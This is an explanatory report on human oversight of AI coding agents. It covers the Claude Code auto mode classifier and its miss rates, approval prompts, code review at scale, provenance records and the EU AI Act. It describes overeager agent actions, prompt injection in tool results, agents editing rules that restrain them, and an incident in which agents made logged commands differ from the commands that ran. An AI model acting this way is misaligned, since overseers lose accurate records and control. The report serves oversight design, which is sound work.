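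Yan's participants still blocked far more than Anthropic's testers. The prompts Yan's participants saw described each action in plain language, the study took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions overstepped the request. Anthropic's testers had to find one dangerous command among many routine ones. The studies differ in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered, but people can clearly catch more than 13.6% in some conditions.

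### How the auto mode classifier works

Auto mode became the default on three of Claude Code's subscription plans in August 2026. By November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). It sorts actions into three tiers, and only the third reaches the classifier:

1. The harness first applies the user's own rules and a built-in list of tools that can't change anything, such as file search. A rule can block an action or require a prompt even in auto mode.
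2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder, because version control can undo them. Some protected files, such as Claude Code's own settings, are an exception.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and attempts to start other agents.

The classifier then works in two stages. The first gives a yes or no without reasoning, and is instructed to block when in doubt. The action runs if the first stage allows it; otherwise, the second stage reasons through the same material before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower check runs only on the few it blocks.

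When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again. If no user is available, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. The original March version ended the run at that point.

The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md file and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's own messages, because they might persuade it that a dangerous action is safe. It doesn't see tool results either, because they may contain a prompt injection. If a planted instruction leads the agent to send passwords to an unknown website, the classifier can still block the tool call because the user never asked for it.

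Because the classifier doesn't see the agent's messages or the tool results, it can't tell whether an agent trying to cancel job abc123 looked up the right job or made up the ID. But Anthropic found that adding both made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. The classifier missed the fewest overeager actions when Anthropic removed the user's messages, but it then blocked things the user had plainly requested.

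A user can also set limits in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying". The classifier then blocks deployment until the user lifts the limit, even if the agent decides the condition has been met. But compaction can remove instructions given only in conversation, including these limits, so a lasting limit belongs in the settings file.

### What the error rates mean for 1,000 actions

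Anthropic published error rates for the classifier in March 2026. On 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. They missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them overeager. At those rates, the expected results are:

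| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 990 | 84 | 4 |
| Overeager actions allowed, out of 10 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The second stage prevents about 80 wrong blocks but lets through one more overeager action. About 12 blocks remain, of which eight are correct. If only one of the 1,000 actions were overeager, there would still be about four wrong blocks and at most one correct one. After a wrong block, the agent usually only has to try another way.

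These figures are only a rough guide. The ten overeager actions are an assumption, and the two error rates come from different test sets. Because the sample of 52 is small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, or one to three of the ten. Even if the classifier stops each overeager action 83% of the time, independently of the others, it stops all ten only about 16% of the time (0.83¹⁰).

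In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who ran agents without any checks, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully approved every action. The August experiment suggests that few people stay that careful, but it doesn't show that the classifier is enough protection on its own.

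### The case for approving rare, irreversible actions

Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's February study appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If only those calls needed approval, a person would get eight approval requests per 1,000 calls. The figure is Claude's estimate for all kinds of agents that use Anthropic's models through its public API, so a software team should measure its own rate.

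Like the clarifying questions discussed earlier, an approval prompt is worthwhile if it prevents more loss, on average, than the interruption causes. Here, though, the person may also miss the problem. Let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong, *h* the chance that the person catches a wrong action, *L* the loss if nobody catches it, and *t* the loss from the interruption. The prompt is worthwhile when *phL* > *t*.

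Suppose one deletion in 1,000 is wrong and people catch only 13.6% of those. If a wrong deletion costs $100,000, each approval prompt saves an average of $13.60, more than a minute of most engineers' time costs. If a wrong deletion costs $100, the prompt saves about a cent. Requiring approval can therefore be worthwhile when a mistake would be very expensive, even if people review carelessly, but carefully reviewing trivial actions wastes time. More prompts also make people less attentive, so they catch fewer mistakes when it matters.

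Some experimental evidence supports focusing reviewers' attention on fewer cases. Jarmak cites a study by Kale and colleagues in which sending people only the cases flagged by an automatic monitor caught about 15% more misbehavior than asking them to review everything, at the same rate of false alarms. The study involved agents trying to hide what they were doing, not everyday programming.

Approval has drawbacks even when it is rare. Work stops if the agent needs an answer at night, and the person may still miss the problem. Making the action reversible is better when possible. In the shop's migration, the agent could rename the old refund table and keep it for a month. Any report that still depended on the table would fail during that time, so the person would know about it before deciding whether to delete the table.

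The user can add "ask" rules for actions that remain irreversible, and these bring up a prompt even in auto mode. The shop might require approval to delete production data, email customers or change who has access to the database. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### What makes an approval step effective

An approval step can look strict but have no effect. Jarmak built a queue to hold actions that only a person could authorize, but an audit found that some scripts went ahead without approval when a required component was missing.

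Jarmak uses four conditions from a framework by Sterz and colleagues to judge whether a person has real control:

- They can stop or change the action.
- They can get the information they need before it happens.
- They are free to use their own judgment, without a forced default or an impossible number of requests.
- They understand that this is their job and intend to do it.

Nobody has validated the proposed framework as a general test, but a team can check its first condition directly. In a test environment, the team can reject an approval request, let another time out, and remove a component the approval step depends on. The action should not run in any of these cases. If the agent changes a command after approval, the harness should require approval again.

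The second condition depends on the prompt. "Run `python drop_old.py`?" tells the approver almost nothing. A better prompt for the shop's deletion would read:

> Permanently delete the table `refunds_old` from the live database (48,210 records). The last backup finished at 02:00 today. Two reports have read this table in the past week.

The last sentence gives the person a reason to refuse. The harness should collect these facts itself where it can, because the agent's description may contain the mistake that led to the request.

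Requiring some extra effort from the approver can also help. Jarmak cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, with 199 participants, in which people relied less on an AI's wrong answers when they had to think before accepting an answer. Participants least liked the methods that worked best. The shop could ask the approver which backup they would restore from, but if it asked this for every command, people would soon type anything to get past the question.

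A rejection also needs to make clear how much it rules out. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If someone refuses the deletion command without saying which they mean, the agent may try to delete the table through the hosting company's website instead.

### Giving an agent more authority gradually

A team doesn't have to choose one level of supervision for everything. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority separately for each class of action, because hundreds of successful service restarts show nothing about whether the agent can safely replace passwords. For restarts, the process might work like this:

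1. The team defines success. The service must work properly afterwards, and the command finishing without an error isn't enough.
2. The agent proposes each restart and a person decides.
3. The team records every proposal, including those that the person rejected or never answered, along with any corrections and later problems.
4. If the record is good enough, the agent may restart that service without asking.
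5. The team reviews the decision after an incident or a change of model, instructions or harness, since the record describes only the old setup.

The approval rate alone can mislead. If a person corrects which database each query runs on and then approves it, the approval rate is 100%, but the agent would query the wrong database every time if it worked alone. Jarmak mentions one practitioner's suggestion to give an agent more authority once people approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged, but no measurement supports that threshold.

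A record with no failures also doesn't prove that the failure rate is low enough. If *n* independent attempts all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 successful restarts, it could be as high as 3%, which may be acceptable if a failed restart can simply be repeated. To show that fewer than one deletion of production data in 1,000 goes wrong, the shop would need about 3,000 deletions without a mistake, and it will probably never have that many.

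Jarmak therefore proposes a permanent "approval floor", under which a person must approve any irreversible action with serious consequences, however often the agent has succeeded before. Jarmak acknowledges that the evidence for this whole approach is thin, and offers it as a starting point to test.

A person should widen an agent's authority only by deliberate choice. Some tools could learn from a user's past approvals and stop requesting approval, but Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a preference. A harness that learned from the testers' approvals in Anthropic's experiment would have come to allow most of the dangerous commands.

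## How can people answer for more work than they can read?

Even if an agent needs approval for only a few actions, somebody has to answer for all the code it writes. Agents now produce code much faster than people can read it. Teams respond by reading less, reading selectively or having other agents read it, and each choice affects whether anyone can really take responsibility for the code.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

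In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, using a panel of 802 of the company's developers.

The developers started using AI tools at different times. The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. This removes the effect of anything that changed everyone's output equally, such as holidays or pressure from the target.

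The average rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month to 44.3. In their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 46% to AI use and the rest to company-wide trends. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

The total number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed as follows:

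| What happened to a pull request | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| A reviewer approved it without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | About 19% | About 84% |

Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but many faults don't lead to a revert. If the shop discovered that staff could refund an order twice, it would probably correct the rule in a new pull request instead of undoing the old one. Faults that nobody has noticed don't lead to reverts either, and people who read less code may notice fewer faults.

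He and colleagues also looked for a rise in bug fixes soon after developers merged AI-written code and found none, but they couldn't match each fix to the change it corrected. They acknowledge that neither measure captures hidden defects, service failures or code that is hard to maintain. The company was an unusually favorable case, with no limits on AI spending and many new repositories. In repositories created before 2022, the gain was about 12% and not statistically significant.

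### More code but few more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a poor comparison because many may have been using AI privately.

The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. With all three, output grew by these factors:

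| Output | Growth |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A release is a packaged version of a program with a version number and a list of changes. Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with further effort, such as human review. If the earlier stage produces *A* times as much and the further effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

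[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *θ* measures how strongly output depends on the earlier stage, and *σ* measures how easily more output from that stage can replace further effort. The researchers estimate *σ* at 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. If *θ* is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and even an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%.

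The estimate of *σ* comes from fitting the model to the pattern in the data, so it doesn't prove that review holds releases back. Design decisions or a shortage of good ideas could have the same effect. Releases are a crude measure, because a release may contain anything from a typo fix to a year's work. The GitHub data covers only public repositories, and a company that updates its website continuously may never publish a release. Releases also don't show whether anyone uses the software. The number of new apps rose in three of the four app marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them.

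Public repositories don't show the same move away from human review that the company does. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the level for human-written ones. But in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Whether review looks stronger or weaker depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

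*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar problem in open-source AI research projects. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the data by contributor eliminated the gap, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors account for much of it.

### Reading every change

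Reading everything makes most sense when there are few changes or when any fault would do serious damage. Besides finding faults, careful reviewers learn how the code works, so they can later repair it or explain it.

The method fails when the number of changes grows but reviewers have no more time to read them. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some of the reviewers who approved without comment may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say, but in the record they look the same as reviewers who only glanced at it.

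Agarwal, Miller and colleagues used a language model to sort the arguments in a sample of 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads about code review, then built a theory from them. Practitioners often describe agents' code as harder to review than a colleague's. They say it looks clean and conventional, which lowers a reviewer's guard, and nobody may be able to explain why it works as it does. These are opinions, some from companies that sell review tools, so the researchers present the theory as a set of claims to test.

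### Sorting changes by risk

A team can instead spend its review time where a missed fault would do the most harm. As with permission prompts, the average loss a review prevents is the chance of a serious fault, times the chance that the review catches it, times the loss the fault would cause if missed. Dividing this by the hours the review takes gives the loss prevented per hour.

Suppose the shop's agents produce 130 changes a week, its engineers have 20 hours for review, and a careful review catches 60% of serious faults. All the figures in this example are invented, but a team could estimate its own from past faults.

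| Type of change | Changes per week | Time per review | Chance of a serious fault | Loss from a fault | Loss prevented per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds and payments | 10 | 1 hour | 5% | $20,000 | $600 |
| Ordinary features | 60 | 30 minutes | 10% | $500 | $60 |
| Text and layout | 60 | 10 minutes | 5% | $50 | $9 |

Reviewing everything would take 50 hours. If the engineers pick changes at random until their 20 hours run out, they cover about 40% of the work and prevent an average of about $3,160 in losses a week. If they review all the payment changes first and then 20 of the features, they prevent $6,600 in losses a week. Forty features and all the text and layout changes still go live without human review.

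The main danger is putting a change in the wrong group. For example, a layout change might round an order's total before the page sends it to the payment service. A program should therefore assign the group based on the files a change touches and the code that depends on them, without relying on the agent's description. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues' sources also describe the opposite mistake of requiring a person to approve every change, which delays routine work needlessly.

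### Reading the specification and the evidence

A reviewer can save time by checking the specification, the test results and a demonstration instead of reading the code. This works best when the important behavior is easy to observe. If good evidence halved the time needed to review each of the shop's features, and reviewers missed no more problems than before, the ten hours left after payments would cover 40 features instead of 20. That would prevent another $600 of losses.

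Jarmak cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people checked an AI's answers more when checking was easier or the stakes were higher. Jarmak also cites a research review by Fok and Weld, which found that explanations help only to the extent that they make checking possible. A recording of the page rejecting a second refund is therefore more useful than an agent's paragraph about why its refund code is correct. The review form can also replace "Have you reviewed this?" with a specific question that is harder to answer without looking, such as "Which limit on refunds changed, and which rejected refund shows that it still works?"

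Evidence covers only what somebody thought to check, so it could easily have missed the shop's unwritten rule about refunding shipping. Reviewers may also stop understanding how the program works. One practitioner compared this kind of review to tasting a dish without reviewing the recipe.

### Letting other agents review

Agents can review every change within minutes, and they don't get tired. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 39% to 46% of the developers surveyed, depending on the use, had used AI to write review comments with a person involved, and 13% to 23% had used it to write them autonomously. OpenAI's team, described earlier, made human review optional.

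Agent reviewers are most useful as a first pass, to catch mistakes before a person reviews the change. People disagree about how many they catch. According to one source cited by Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, the review tool CodeRabbit found about 82% of planted bugs. Others complain that such tools miss faults that appear only under heavy load and flag safe code. A team has to measure its own reviewing model against human experts. It also shouldn't expect two agents to make independent mistakes, since both may misread the same specification in the same way.

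Even a very accurate reviewing agent can't take responsibility. If it approves the refund code and the shop loses money, a person still has to explain the loss and repair the program, possibly after reading that code for the first time. Using agents as the only reviewers therefore suits changes that are easy to undo and easy for another developer to understand later.

### Sampling after the merge

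Sampling means letting changes through and then having a person read a random selection of them. It doesn't delay the work, and it shows how often the other methods fail. Jarmak recommends reviewing some of the changes that an automatic monitor didn't flag, because otherwise the team never learns what the monitor misses.

In the example above, the shop could spend one of its 20 hours each week reviewing six random text and layout changes. It would have to give up two feature reviews, which would prevent only $51 less in losses a week on average. After ten weeks, the engineers would have read 60 of these changes. If none belonged in a riskier group, the true share of misplaced changes could still be as high as about 5%, or three a week, by the 3/*n* rule from the previous section.

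Sampling usually reveals common problems but often misses rare ones. A person who reads 5% of changes at random has a 5% chance of reading any particular faulty one, and by then it is already live. That risk is acceptable for a change to a page heading, but not for one that could pay customers twice.

How people should divide their attention across AI output is an open question, according to He and colleagues. For a team like the shop's, the arithmetic supports having agents review everything first. People then read the payment changes in full, use evidence to review features faster, and check a small sample to test whether the sorting works.

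### Bainbridge's irony

Any method that reserves people for the difficult cases deprives them, over time, of the practice they need to handle those cases. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983, writing about industrial plants. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to do what the machine can't. Those cases are rare and hard, and handling them requires a good sense of how the system normally behaves, which people used to get from the routine work.

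In the shop, an engineer who used to write refund code every week now sees it only when an agent has failed to fix a fault. The engineer must then understand unfamiliar code quickly, while customers are waiting. Jarmak makes the same connection to software agents but notes that this is an analogy, not a measured result.

Practitioners also worry that superficial reviews will lead to worse reviews later. People learn to review partly by writing code and by receiving careful reviews, and they get less of both if agents write the code and reviews become superficial. This effect is plausible, particularly for beginners, but Agarwal, Miller and colleagues' documents show only that people worry about it.

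Some research supports this. He and colleagues cite a study by Martin-Lopez and colleagues as evidence that AI assistants weaken developers' understanding and ownership of code. They also cite work by Fawzy and colleagues, in which the ability to check AI output remained concentrated among experienced developers and access to AI widened the gap. But they cite only a conceptual framework for the claim that long reliance erodes such skills, which is weaker support than a measurement.

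There is more direct evidence that reviewers come to rely too much on agents. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more agent-written changes and commented less over time. Some of this could be justified if the agents improved. In an earlier study by Barke and colleagues, described by Jarmak, 20 programmers checked code suggestions only superficially when they believed they already knew the solution, but compared and revised them when they were still exploring. Reviewers may therefore need more prompting to check a familiar-looking change closely than a strange one.

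Deadlines could make errors from trusting an AI more severe. In a study of pathologists by Rosbach and colleagues, also cited by Jarmak, time pressure had this effect, though it didn't make such errors more frequent. The numbers may differ for code, but the finding is a reason not to hurry the most important reviews.

Jarmak advises teams to set aside time for people to practice handling rare failures. The shop could have each engineer repair one refund fault a month without an agent, or hide a known fault among the changes they review in a test system. The second exercise would also show whether 60% is a realistic catch rate.

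### Who answers for a change

Every change needs a person who can explain it and has the authority to stop it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which surveyed 239 practitioners, recommends that projects decide how to treat a pull request by its evidence, scope, ownership and risk, not by whether AI wrote it. Respondents proposed safeguards such as sending each change to the owner of the affected code and controlling the review queue. Such limits put more of the burden on whoever submits the work. Without them, one developer with many agents can use up everyone else's time.

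A named owner needs the real control described in the previous section. An engineer who receives 50 agent-written changes on Friday afternoon, all due to go live that evening, is named as their owner but lacks that control. A team can prevent this by limiting how many changes may wait for one person and pausing the agents when the queue is full.

### Who owns the environment

The environment also needs an owner, since one careless edit to a context file or permission rule can affect every later change. In Thoughtworks' *The harness is a product*, Geraldo (2026) describes what a team without an owner often has six months after a successful prototype: a folder of text files, some scripts, a settings file with three disabled experiments, and one person who knows why the retry code exists. The article is professional advice from a technology consultancy, not a study.

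Geraldo recommends treating the harness like any other product, with a named owner, version numbers and tests. Teams should share skills and tool connections as versioned packages instead of copying prompts between repositories. A copied prompt has no record of its source and doesn't receive corrections made to the original.

The article suggests building tests from 20 or 30 jobs that the agent really does, each with a way to score it, and storing them beside the harness. The team reruns them after every meaningful change, records cost and time as well as scores, and has people judge a sample for qualities such as style. The tests need their own owner, because a representative set may become misleading within a few months.

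A set that small can catch a serious breakdown, but it can't reliably detect a modest improvement, as the earlier example with 140 tasks showed. So a team should use these tests to block harmful changes, and run more tasks or repeat the runs before concluding that a change helped.

### When an agent edits its own rules

An agent that keeps running into an outdated command is well placed to suggest a correction, but it may also "correct" a rule that exists to restrain it. Geraldo sets three conditions for letting a harness improve itself: tests that measure the effect, a record of which changes the agent made, and a quick way to undo them. With these in place, the agent may propose a change, but a person approves it.

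That person should normally be the owner of the environment. At the shop, an agent could open a pull request to correct a test command in AGENTS.md, and the owner could approve it in a minute. A request for network access or an edit to a protected test should get a slower review that involves someone from security or payments. The agent must not hold credentials that would let it merge either change. The owner should also regularly compare the current rules with those at the last full review, to catch small edits that each loosen a control.

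### A record of how each change came about

When a fault appears months after code was written, the team needs to know which model wrote it, under what instructions and with what access. Gertler and colleagues propose a standard record for this. It covers the released version of the harness, the parts that may change, the actual configuration when a run starts, any important changes during the run, and the configuration and outcome at the end. They count a change as important if it alters the model, one of the harness's main components, or the ability to keep and undo changes.

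For a refund change at the shop, the record might contain:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Harness and model | Exact version of each |
| Parts that may change | Project code and context file, but not protected tests or permission rules |
| Start of the run | Saved copies of AGENTS.md, the tool list, permission rules and sandbox settings |
| Changes during the run | At 14:10 the agent requested access to a library site; the owner allowed it for 30 minutes |
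| End of the run | The submitted version of the code, the test results and the final settings |

The shop should also record who approved the merge and what they examined. An entry such as "Read the specification and the refund test, but not the code" is more useful to a later investigator than a name and a green tick.

Gertler and colleagues found that Claude Code's documentation covers many of the release details but describes no built-in record of a run's full starting configuration and no dedicated log of important changes. A team can reconstruct parts of these from session logs and version control. A configuration record is more reliable if a program generates it from the actual settings, because a separate document soon goes out of date.

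The agent must not be able to edit the record, but that isn't enough. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, agents shared ways to make the recorded commands differ from the commands that ran. Gertler and colleagues report that investigators found this in parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though always on a small scale. So the team also needs an outside source to check the record against, such as the operating system's log.

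### What the law requires

The EU AI Act sets related duties for systems it classes as high-risk. According to Gertler and colleagues, Article 11 and Annex IV require technical documentation, including how components fit together, how the provider tested the system, and which later changes it planned in advance. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, which includes being able to override or stop it and staying aware that they may trust its output too much.

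High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or judge whether someone can repay a loan. An agent that edits the shop's orders page wouldn't normally count. But if a company uses agents to build a hiring system, it must document that system no matter how little of the code its staff have read. The records described above would help, although the Act doesn't require any particular record of the harness.

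The Act became law in 2024, and most of its duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. A provider therefore has to check which timetable is in force as well as whether its system is high-risk. Gertler and colleagues also point to laws in Colorado, California and South Korea, but these cover different systems and companies, and none requires documentation of every software agent.
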